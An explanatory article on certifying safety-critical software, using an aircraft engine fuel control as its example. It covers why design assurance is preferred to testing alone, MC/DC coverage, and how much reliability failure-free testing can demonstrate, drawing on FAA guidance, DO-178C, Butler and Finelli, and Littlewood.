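# Why testing cannot replace design in safety certification, and whether every combination of software settings must be tested

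## What does certifying safety-critical software involve?

Safety certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets the safety rules for its use. It covers software whose wrong output can injure people, such as the software in aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems, railway signalling and cars. The authority judges mostly from the developer's evidence, which includes requirements, design documents, reviews, analyses and test results. Regulators call the developer the "applicant".

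Certifiers expect the software's behaviour to follow from written requirements and a reasoned design, and they use tests to check that reasoning. An applicant with excellent test results but no explanation of why the software works would generally not get a certificate for a critical function. People disagree about whether this is sound engineering or partly habit. The disagreement is stronger when software has more combinations of settings than anyone could test, and stronger still when it learns its behaviour from data.

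### One function, from hazard to approval

In modern jet engines, for example, a computer controls the fuel, which a hydromechanical unit meters in older ones. The computer reads the pilot's power lever and a set of sensors, works out how much fuel the engine should burn, and moves a valve.

The safety work starts before anyone has chosen a computer. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list what the function does for the aircraft and work out what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. The list of failures is often short even when the system is complicated. The main US guidance for large airplanes is *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA's advisory circulars are non-binding advice on how to meet a regulation. This one gives the example of a system that predicts windshear. Its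 software may be complex, but its failures amount to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. For the fuel control, the list might be too little fuel, too much, a flow that surges up and down, or no response to the lever. Crews train for the loss of one engine of two, but losing both can destroy the airplane, and the FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014) warns that electronic control increases the risk of failures affecting more than one engine.

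The next step is to write requirements, which state what the system must do or must never do, in terms that someone can check it against. The engine guidance, for example, requires that moving the power lever forward increase thrust continuously, with no stretch where moving it further reduces thrust. Engineers break a statement like that down until a programmer can act on it. A software requirement might give the fuel command for each lever position, altitude and air temperature, plus the fastest rate at which the command may change. This stage gets a lot of attention because a program can perfectly satisfy a requirement that is wrong. According to the FAA, hidden design faults in a propulsion system typically come from incomplete or inaccurate requirements.

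Then the designers choose an architecture, perhaps two computer channels with no mechanical backup, and divide the software into parts. Programmers write the code and trace each piece back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement is a problem even if it looks harmless, because it does something nobody asked for.

Verification means checking the product against its requirements, and it involves much more than testing. Pothon (2012) reports in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that the committee revising the aviation software standard removed the word "process" from the heading "Software Testing Process" because verification combines reviews, analyses and tests. For the fuel control, the FAA wants the software tested together with the rest of the control system, either on a complete engine or on a rig that simulates the system. Other tests expose the equipment to heat, vibration,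 lightning effects and strong radio fields.

Validation is checking that the requirements, or the finished product, suit the real need. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the difference this way: verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly, validation whether they built the right system. A fuel control that faithfully follows a badly chosen acceleration limit passes verification and should fail validation. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for a data set on which they tune a model. That is a different thing altogether.)

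The fuel control goes through two stages of approval. The FAA certifies the engine first, sometimes before anyone knows which aircraft will use it, so the engine maker states its assumptions about the aircraft in the installation instructions. The aircraft maker must then show that the installed engine meets the aircraft rules. The regulator also considers how the applicant produced the software. An older wording of the engine rule, reproduced on the aviation website Pilotfriend, required approval of the method used to design and implement the software.

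### How severity sets a probability and a software level

The hazard assessment sorts failure conditions into five classes by their worst effect. Under the US rule for large airplanes, § 25.1309, failure conditions with worse effects must be less likely. The table combines the FAA's classes and probabilities with the software levels of DO-178C, the aviation software standard.

| Class | Typical worst effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
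|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
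| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so the catastrophic target looks like the product of some very careful measurement. It isn't. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated roughly that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems. That left one in ten million hours for all system hazards together. Adding up every hazard on a real aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

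$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour.}$$

The FAA has kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It treats the figure as an aid to judgment, and meeting it is not enough. With narrow exceptions, a design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low the failure's calculated probability. An applicant also cannot rely on a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

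The software level and the probability both come from the same judgment of severity. The level sets how much assurance work the developer must do and how much of the checking must come from people other than the authors. It does not correspond to a failure rate, so a developer who has done everything level A requires still cannot enter 10⁻⁹ for the software in the aircraft's probability calculation.

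### Worn parts and wrong programs

To see why not, compare the valve with the program that moves it. A valve wears as its seals harden and its surfaces erode, and engineers can measure the rate at which a large batch of identical valves fails. Some fail early because they were badly made, and more fail late because of age. In the long period between, the failure rate is roughly constant, and the FAA wants that rate used in safety calculations. If a part fails at a constant rate $\lambda$, its chance of failing within $t$ hours is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is very nearly $\lambda t$ when $\lambda t$ is small.

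This makes redundancy very effective. Suppose the electronics of one control channel fail once in 100,000 hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the chance of losing that channel is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If there is a second, independent channel and both work at the start of the flight, the chance of losing both is the square of that, 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, so two fairly ordinary channels would both fail less than once in a billion flight hours.

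Software doesn't wear out. If a program has a fault, a programmer or the person who wrote the requirement introduced it, and every copy has had it since delivery. The fault shows only when a particular input triggers it. For example, the pilot might have to pull the lever back during the half second in which the computer is switching away from a broken temperature sensor. Both channels run the same program on the same readings, so they make the same mistake together. Squaring the failure probability of one channel, which worked for the electronics, therefore doesn't work for software faults.

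Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which redundant channels fail together from one cause. The FAA includes errors in requirements, design and implementation among the possible causes. If an applicant cannot show that failures are independent of each other, the FAA counts them as a single failure.

Probability still has a place in software. Weather, pilots and broken sensors occasionally produce an input that triggers a fault, so over many flights the failures would look random. Their frequency would depend on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs in real use. An engineer could calculate that frequency directly only by knowing which faults remain and how often flights trigger them, and an engineer who knew that would fix the faults. The alternative is to run the software and count failures, but measuring the rate of a one-in-a-billion event this way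 takes a very long time.

### Design assurance in place of a failure rate

The FAA's definitions reflect the same difference. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended. For developers, an error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures. It applies its probability figures only to hazards that it calls "statistically controllable".

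Errors are handled instead through design assurance ("development assurance" in the circular), a set of planned activities (requirements work, reviews, tracing, analysis, tests) meant to prevent and remove design errors. The more severe the possible effects, the more rigorous the activities have to be.

AC 25.1309-1B justifies this by the limits of testing. Engineers traditionally found design errors through exhaustive tests and direct inspection, and the FAA still accepts that approach for simple systems with few functions. For complex or highly integrated systems, it says exhaustive testing may be impossible, since nobody can determine all the system states, or impractical "because of the number of tests that must be accomplished". For example, three 16-bit sensor readings have 2⁴⁸ possible combinations. A rig running a thousand tests a second would need about 8,900 years to test them all,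 even without varying the order in which the readings arrive, which also affects how a fuel control responds.

Testing will miss some errors for that reason, but this doesn't fully explain why nobody calculates a rate for the errors that remain. The 2024 circular doesn't spell out why, but the edition it replaced, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), does. There the FAA wrote that the circular's methods were generally not directly applicable to software because "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" remaining after design, development and test. In both editions, the FAA refers applicants to the DO-178 series for software.

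DO-178C is the current standard in that series. RTCA and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards in the United States and Europe, wrote it to succeed DO-178B of 1992; it sets objectives for the developer to meet and, as Pothon explains, stays independent of any particular technology. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems across industries, from chemical plants to machinery, and grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, with grades from A to D. (Beware of the letters. A is the strictest level in aviation and the least strict of the four on the road.)

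*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes this approach as standards-based, meaning that the guidelines generally specify the assurance processes, the documents to produce and the kinds of review and test. The alternative is a safety case, in which the applicant presents explicit safety claims, the evidence for them and the argument connecting the two, and has more freedom to choose methods. The National Academies cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example of this alternative. The applicant must still explain why the evidence supports the claims, so test results alone are not enough.

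### Three roles for data

Engineers working on the fuel control use data all the time, for purposes that are easy to run together.

Engineers use some of the data to shape the design. They run a prototype engine on a stand, measure how much fuel it takes to disturb the airflow through the compressor at each speed, and set the fuel limits accordingly. A reviewer can follow and dispute the reasoning that leads from the measurements to the limits.

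Other data configure the product. For example, a manufacturer may use one control program for two versions of an engine with different thrust ratings, and store the values that differ in a parameter file, which accompanies the program and changes how it behaves. DO-178C calls this a Parameter Data Item File and has rules for it. Pothon lists the subject among the gaps in the earlier standard that DO-178C filled.

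Test data serve a third purpose, which is to check the finished control. Engineers feed it chosen or recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the requirements. They try not to use these data during design, because a test is more informative when the designer has not already fitted the product to it.

In conventional software the three roles are fairly easy to tell apart, because written requirements and a design come between the measurements and the code. A learned system, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, has much less between the two. The National Academies observe that engineers use data to train, calibrate and verify such components, and that the data in effect specify correct functioning. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

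## Why are test data used to check a design and not to make it?

Certifiers expect developers to use the requirements to work out what critical software should do, and to write the program from a design they can explain. Tests then show whether anyone made a mistake. On this view, developers shouldn't choose a design because it did well on the tests, and good results can't replace the explanation.

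The view that test data should check a design, not make it, appears in print more often in parts than as a whole. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which explains part of DO-178B and was written by staff of NASA, Rockwell Collins, Boeing and the FAA, comes close to stating it in full. It says that verification "does not produce software" and that it is impractical to get quality by "testing or analyzing in" at the end of development. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) supplies the other part. It explains that engineers traditionally specify and program the behaviour they intend, whereas in machine learning an algorithm infers the behaviour from data.

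Both describe practice, and neither rules out designing from test data or shows that it fails, so the case for using test data only to check a design rests on three arguments. First, a test gives direct evidence only about the inputs it ran. Second, data that helped to choose a design cannot provide a fair check of it. Third, passing tests do not reveal behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Inputs that nobody tried

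The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, begins with a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and each multiplication took some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, testing every pair would take about 11,400 years.

The circuit would perform practically none of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need all of them to be right. Someone who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concludes that the only hope is to look inside the box and reason from its structure. As a corollary, he says that programmers can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". In context, the remark supports his demand that programmers structure a program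 so that they can argue convincingly that it is correct, though people usually quote it alone as a complaint about testing.

He gives a small example of such an argument. A program holds two numbers, $r$ and $d$, with $0 \le r < d$. It halves $d$ and then, if $d \le r$, subtracts $d$ from $r$. The condition $0 \le r < d$ still holds at the end. After the halving, $r$ is less than $2d$, so if $d \le r$, the subtraction leaves $r$ at least 0 and less than $d$. Otherwise, $r$ is already less than $d$. These two cases cover every possible pair of numbers, so the proof does not require running the program.

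The argument covered every input, but it assumed that halving is exact. If the program works in whole numbers and drops remainders, then starting from $d = 5$ and $r = 4$, it gets $d = 2$ and then $r = 2$, so $r$ is no longer smaller than $d$. A single test with an odd number could expose the mistake. This is roughly the role the stance gives to tests, which are good at finding a false assumption in an argument that covers far more cases than they do.

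Testers constantly rely on the design, often without noticing. Someone who checks the fuel command at 10,000 and 20,000 feet and expects it to be right at 15,000 is assuming, from knowledge of the design, that the same formula applies in between. The two tests would give the same results even if a programmer had written a special case for 15,000 feet.

A modest test cannot give enough confidence in each component of a large program. Dijkstra estimates that if each of $N$ components is correct with probability $p$, the whole program has a probability of something like $p^N$ of being correct. For a thousand components at 99.9% each, that is about 37%.

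His remark is too strong if taken literally. The newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that when a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all does prove it correct. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide to what changed between the two editions of the aviation software standard, lists "Exhaustive Input Testing" among the alternative methods in DO-178C, but it isn't feasible for most software that matters.

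Ron Jeffries, defending the test-heavy approach called Extreme Programming, calls the saying "formally correct, and completely misleading" because inspection and formal proof cannot give complete certainty either. He is right about certainty, as the halving example shows, but the argument for design needs only a reason to expect the right behaviour on inputs that nobody tried. A list of passed tests doesn't contain such a reason. Testing alone comes closest when testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile, because they can then use the results to estimate a statistical upper limit on how often failures are likely to occur.

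### The best of a hundred designs

Suppose a team has 100 candidate designs for the fuel control. Each gives a wrong command on 1% of inputs, and the inputs that defeat one design have nothing to do with those that defeat another. The team runs all of them on 300 test inputs that it has drawn at random. For any one design, the chance of a clean pass is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%. The chance that at least one of the hundred passes cleanly is

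$$1 - (1 - 0.049)^{100} \approx 0.993.$$

On average, about five designs will pass. The team picks one and accurately reports 300 tests without a failure, but that design still gets one command in a hundred wrong.

If the team had settled on a single design before running anything, the same result would have been decent evidence, because a design that bad passes only one time in twenty. The test inputs are identical in both cases. What spoils the evidence is that the team used the results to make its choice. (The figure of 99% does depend on the designs failing on different inputs. If all hundred failed on the same ones, they would pass or fail together, and the chance of finding a clean one would still be 5%.)

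Using a fresh test set fixes this problem. On 300 new inputs, the chosen design has a 95% chance of failing at least once, the same as any other design with its failure rate.

Selecting by test results does help. Suppose one of the hundred designs is faultless and the other 99 are as before. Picking blindly finds the faultless design 1% of the time, while picking at random among the designs that passed finds it about 20% of the time. In the remaining 80% or so of cases, the team picks a faulty design that has a perfect test score.

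In practice, an aviation programmer would write one fuel control rather than a hundred, run the tests, fix whatever failed and run them again. Each fix makes a new candidate, which the programmer keeps because it passes. At worst, the programmer adds a special case for every failed test and ends up with a program that stores 300 correct answers and gives nonsense for everything else. A fresh test set would catch that program, but only once. If the team studies the new failures and changes the design to remove them, the second set is no longer an independent check either.

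For learned components, the National Academies recommend that a separate verification team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. Conventional aviation software depends more on having different people write the program and the tests than on keeping the tests secret. Testers work from requirements that the programmers can also read, so a programmer can often guess the tests. This is tolerable because the test results are not the main reason for trusting the program. A programmer who finds and corrects a faulty line can explain why the correction should work for other inputs. Without that explanation, trust depends much more on the test results, so it matters a great deal who saw the test data and when.

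### Behaviour that nobody asked for

The fuel-control program might contain a leftover maintenance routine that closes the valve when a certain sequence of signals arrives. If no requirement covers the routine, testers working from the requirements have no reason to send that sequence, and the program could pass every test they write.

Tracing code back to requirements should catch this. According to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, the trace under DO-178C runs from the source code through low-level software requirements up to the system requirements. A reviewer who tries to trace the maintenance routine will find no requirement for it.

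Reviewers can miss things, so aviation adds a measurement called structural coverage. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. Any part that never ran needs an explanation. The tests may be incomplete, in which case developers can add more tests based on requirements, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes. Or someone may have forgotten to write down a requirement, or the code may not belong in the program. If testers instead read the code first and wrote tests to reach every line, they would exercise the maintenance routine and the measurement would show no gaps.

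*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) describes several grades of coverage. The weakest, statement coverage, requires tests to execute every statement at least once. Decision coverage also requires every decision, a true-or-false expression that controls which code runs next, to evaluate to both true and false. A decision may combine several conditions, and condition/decision coverage requires each of those to take both values too. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires each condition to change the decision's outcome while the others stay fixed. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, DO-178B required MC/DC only for level A.

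Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* illustrates the difference with the expression "(A or B) and C". In the fuel control, A could mean that the turbine is too hot, B that the shaft is spinning too fast and C that the sensors are healthy. The program would reduce fuel when the whole expression is true. Two tests, one with everything true and one with everything false, are enough for condition/decision coverage. But these tests are weak, because both would still pass if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", and a turbine that overheated at normal speed would then keep getting full fuel.

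Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | A: too hot | B: too fast | C: sensors healthy | Reduce fuel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | yes |
| 2 | false | false | true | no |
| 3 | false | true | true | yes |
| 4 | true | false | false | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. The outcome also changes between tests 2 and 3, which differ only in B, and between tests 1 and 4, which differ only in C. The mistaken "and" now fails on test 1. As the tool maker LDRA explains, MC/DC needs at least $n + 1$ tests for $n$ conditions, which have $2^n$ possible combinations. A decision with six conditions could therefore need as few as 7 tests instead of 64.

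Running fewer tests can let a fault through. Suppose the programmer wrote "A or B, but not both". All four tests pass, and the coverage tool reports full MC/DC for the faulty code. Yet the program does not cut the fuel when the turbine is too hot and the shaft is too fast at the same time. A reviewer comparing that line with the requirement has a good chance of noticing the error, which is one reason certifiers want the review as well as the tests.

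*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* distinguishes three purposes that MC/DC can serve. MC/DC makes the tests thorough. It also forces the requirements to be detailed, because tests written from vague requirements would never reach all the branches in the code. Finally, it exposes code that appears unreachable, which experience has shown may run in circumstances the requirements did not cover. A cheaper method that matched only the thoroughness would not serve the other two purposes.

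Critics in the aviation industry have called MC/DC expensive and poor at finding errors. Companies rarely publish their testing data, so Dupuy and Leveson tried MC/DC on about 6,000 lines of attitude control software for HETE-2, a scientific satellite that MIT was building for NASA. They tested the software's functions first, measured coverage, and then wrote more tests to cover what the first ones had missed.

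Most of the code that the first tests had missed handled errors. The satellite carried two magnetometers, but no test had simulated the failure of one. The analysis also found that nothing ever called one function, which limited the magnetic coils and was unnecessary because another part of the program already did this. Other limit checks could never run, and the developers removed them. Dupuy and Leveson report that the added tests found important errors that functional testing could not detect, including some that condition/decision coverage would have missed. The MC/DC work took about 40% of the total testing time.

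This supports the case for coverage, but the evidence comes from one program, which the researchers say is not enough to settle the matter. Some of the gaps also look avoidable, since a functional tester could have simulated a broken magnetometer. And coverage cannot reveal code that a programmer forgot to write, because it only identifies existing code that no test reached. On HETE-2, functional testing found several missing conditions and missing default cases.

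### Designs that do come from data

A control engineer could object that hardly anyone uses test data only to check a design. Engineers tune gains, the numbers that set how strongly a controller reacts to an error, by watching how a rig responds. They fill in fuel maps from engine runs, and their physical models contain coefficients fitted to measurements. All of this would break a rule against using test data to make a design.

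The rule that test data are used to check a design and not to make it is wrong if it forbids any use of measurements in the design. The software on the HETE-2 satellite chose between two inertia matrices, sets of numbers describing how the satellite resists rotation, according to whether the solar paddles were open or folded. Engineers could not derive those numbers from the requirements alone. They had to measure the satellite's mass and dimensions or calculate them from its parts. But the numbers go into equations of motion that engineers already understand, and a mechanical engineer can say roughly how opening the paddles should change the numbers.

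Knowing what a number is for makes errors in it easier to spot. The functional tests on the HETE-2 satellite found a threshold of 1.7453 radians per second (100 degrees per second) that should have been 0.0017453 (a tenth of a degree per second). At 100 degrees per second, the satellite would make a full turn every 3.6 seconds. Anyone who knows what the threshold is for can see that this is absurd without running a test.

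With a fixed structure, the data can also show that the designer was wrong. Suppose engineers fit a straight line to 50 measurements of fuel flow at different valve positions. The line has only two adjustable numbers, so if the true relation is curved, the points will visibly miss it. A polynomial with 50 adjustable coefficients will go through all 50 points whatever they are, including any measurement errors. Its perfect fit, like the clean record of the best of a hundred bad designs, is therefore little evidence that it is correct.

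Despite the objection, a narrower rule still holds, which is that data may set a few quantities inside a structure that someone can explain, as long as other data check the result. The structure gives a reason to trust the program between the measured points, and a reviewer can trace each quantity to its purpose.

"Few" has no agreed limit, and being able to explain the settings probably matters more than how many there are. A fuel map covering 20 shaft speeds and 15 altitudes has 300 entries, but a reviewer can plot it and ask why one entry differs sharply from its neighbours. A single gain can be harder to defend. An engineer who lowered it until the engine stopped surging on the rig may have no other reason for choosing that value. The engineer can explain the value if a calculation then shows that the control stays stable over a range of gains around it, and at altitudes the rig never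 simulated.

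## How much reliability can failure-free testing demonstrate?

If testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile and every test passes, halving the upper limit they can put on the failure rate requires doubling the number of tests. The number needed is impractically large for the failure rates required in aviation, but it can be manageable for a reactor shutdown system or a small monitoring program.

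### The limit after n passes

Let $p$ be the probability that the program fails on one randomly drawn input. If the tests are independent, meaning that one result does not change the odds of the next, the chance that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

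After 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/300, or 1%, which is the earlier fuel-control example in reverse. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3, because $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$.

The formula also works for a program that runs continuously. If the program fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the upper limit on $\lambda$ is $3/T$ at 95% confidence or $4.6/T$ at 99%.

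"95% confidence" means that a program worse than the limit would have failed at least one test 95% of the time or more. The probability that this particular program is better than the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe about the program before the tests.

| Failure probability per test, or rate per hour | Clean tests or hours, 95% confidence | Clean tests or hours, 99% confidence | The 99% figure as continuous running |
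|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 5 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 525 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

The last row is the FAA's figure for catastrophic failures. Daniels and Tudor (2022) report in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that an annex to IEC 61508 gives the same 4.6 billion hours for its strictest level. They count about 27,000 commercial jets in service. Even if all of these jets carried the same program and flew day and night, they would need about 19 years to collect the hours.

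Testers can still calculate a limit after one failure, provided that nobody changes the program. The 95% limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so they need over 50% more tests to support the same claim. In safety-critical work, though, somebody will want to fix the fault, and the calculation would not apply to the changed program.

### A million years of testing

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center. They used a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, or about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's target.

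They considered life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system under real operating conditions until a chosen number of failures, $r$, has occurred. If $n$ copies run at once and engineers replace any that fail, the expected duration is

$$D = \mu_0 \, \frac{r}{n},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the mean time to failure. With $r = 1$, a single copy needs 1,141,550 years. Ten copies need 114,155 years, a hundred need 11,415, and ten thousand still need 114. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems cost so much that test programmes can rarely afford more than ten.

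Stopping at the first failure gives the shortest test, but it is a poor one. If the engineers set the pass mark so that they wrongly reject a good system only 5% of the time, they will accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts that second risk to about 1%, but the expected duration with ten thousand copies rises to 342 years. (The $3/n$ rule answers a slightly different question, since it counts only clean hours. For this target it would require about 3.4 million years from one copy.)

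### Counting inputs instead of hours

Software fails on inputs, so the number of hours depends on how fast the inputs arrive. Let $K$ be the number of inputs per unit of time in service, $t$ the length of the mission, $P$ the allowed probability of failure in the mission, and $R$ the time it takes to test one input. The mission contains $Kt$ inputs, so each may fail with a probability of about $P/(Kt)$. A program that just meets the target would therefore fail once in $Kt/P$ inputs on average, and Butler and Finelli's expected test time is

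$$D \approx \frac{RKt}{P}.$$

They calculated it for the same 10-hour mission, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Testing seems feasible for a system that rarely receives input. If it receives one input a month, it has only about a 1.4% chance of receiving any during a 10-hour mission, so the allowed probability of failure per input is about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Checking this takes around 14 million tests, which a computer running ten a second would finish in 16 days. Demonstrating it with 99% confidence would take about 74 days, if no test failed.

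Butler and Finelli warn against expecting too much from this. A digital flight control system takes in ten or more inputs a second, and testers cannot slow it down. Systems with rare inputs usually do more computing on each one, so a tenth of a second is optimistic. A person or program must also check each answer, which often takes longer than producing it. They conclude that the method can work for a very slow system that engineers can test very quickly, but that such systems are usually not real-time systems.

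### Fixing faults as testing goes on

Developers normally test a program, fix what fails, and test again, rather than running one unchanged version throughout, so the program improves. With a reliability growth model, an engineer fits a curve to the failures seen so far and extends it to predict how reliable the latest version is.

In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, program A1 failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, 11% after the second, and 0.26%, 0.21%, 0.12% and 0.077% after the next four. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. On that line, each fix divides the failure probability by about four.

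At ten inputs a second, the 10-hour target allows a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line drops below this once the developers have removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it at that rate would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time needed to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

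An easier case assumed one input a minute, testing a thousand times faster than real time, and a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Program A1 then needed 17 fixes, the last of which took 42 years. Across all six programs, the last fix took between 19 and 66 years.

These figures assume that the line continues, which A1's data give some reason to doubt. Most of A1's improvement came from the early fixes. The last three together reduced the failure probability only from 0.26% to 0.077%, a factor of about 1.5 each rather than four. At that pace, A1 would need roughly 65 more fixes after the sixth, not 17. Six data points are too few to determine which pace is right, and the prediction extrapolates eleven orders of magnitude beyond them.

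Reliability normally improves more slowly as testing continues. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures for a command and control system. Its estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, and 1,054 seconds after 130 failures and 74,364 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much running time had increased the estimate less than fourfold.

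This is because faults differ in how often they cause failures, and testers tend to find the frequent ones first. In data from large IBM systems that Littlewood reproduces, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those takes a very long time and barely improves the program.

Littlewood's more serious objection for safety-critical software, which applies even when the target is modest, is that a growth model assumes fixes work, at least on average. The latest fix may have introduced a new fault, and the earlier failures don't limit how bad that fault could be. The cautious response is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. The developer is then back to $3/n$, with $n$ restarting from zero.

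### Starting from what the assessor believes

In a Bayesian calculation, the assessor states prior beliefs explicitly as probabilities over the possible failure rates, then revises them using the test results. Littlewood reports that, according to a result he and Lorenzo Strigini published in 1993, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure has only about an even chance of surviving another $t_0$ hours.

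One can derive this by giving every failure rate equal weight at the start, to represent an assessor who knows nothing. A rate $\lambda$ would produce $t_0$ clean hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, so high rates lose most of their weight. The revised distribution has density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours over that distribution gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

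which is one half when $t = t_0$. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 99% chance of getting through the next 10. To bring the chance of failure in those 10 hours down to 10⁻⁹, $t_0$ has to be 10¹⁰ hours, the same million-odd years that Butler and Finelli found by another route. The assessor can also say that the rate has a 95% chance of being below $3/t_0$, so with this starting point, "95%" really does mean what people usually take it to mean.

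Equal weights are an odd description of ignorance, however. They treat a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as no less likely than a rate between zero and one, and nobody would bring a program that bad to a regulator. An assessor could reasonably start with more confidence than that. If the starting weights fall off as $e^{-\lambda b}$ instead, the chance of survival becomes

$$\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}.$$

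The initial confidence therefore counts as $b$ extra hours of clean running. This can help a lot with a modest claim. But an assessor who has seen 10,000 clean hours and wants to claim a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in the next 10 hours must start with confidence worth about 10¹⁰ hours, a million times the length of the test. The test then adds almost nothing, and the claim depends on whatever justified the initial confidence.

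### When the assumptions fail

The calculations assume that the tests are independent and match real use, that the testers can recognise a wrong output, and that the software doesn't change. Most, but not all, violations of these assumptions make the software look more reliable than it is.

If the operational profile used for testing omits a situation that occurs in service, the calculated limit on failure probability comes out too low. Suppose a program always fails on a combination of sensor faults that arises once in 100,000 demands, and the testers never thought of that combination. A claim of 10⁻³ still holds, because the true failure probability is far below it, but a claim of 10⁻⁶ is wrong by a factor of at least ten. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, make the same point about small errors in the profile. They add that a large error could in theory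 make the estimate wrong by any amount, and that testers have no definitive way to measure a profile's accuracy. If the tests instead contain more hard cases than real use does, a failure-free run is better evidence than the formula allows.

John Musa, who used these methods at AT&T Bell Labs, estimated that finding the profile takes between one person-week and one person-year for most projects. It is harder for new software because no records of its use exist yet, and adding a feature can change how often people use the existing ones.

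**Independence.** A fuel control that reads its sensors ten times a second receives 36,000 inputs an hour, but each is nearly the same as the one before. If a hundred successive inputs count as only one independent test, the limit is $300/n$ rather than $3/n$. Littlewood and Strigini would often count a sequence of readings as a single test for a flight control system. Salako (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*).

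However, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that assuming independence is sometimes the cautious choice. They also found that in some situations a clean record gives an assessor less confidence than a record with some failures. A plausible explanation is that strongly correlated tests tend to pass or fail together, so a long run of passes can strengthen the suspicion that the testers have in effect run only a handful of tests.

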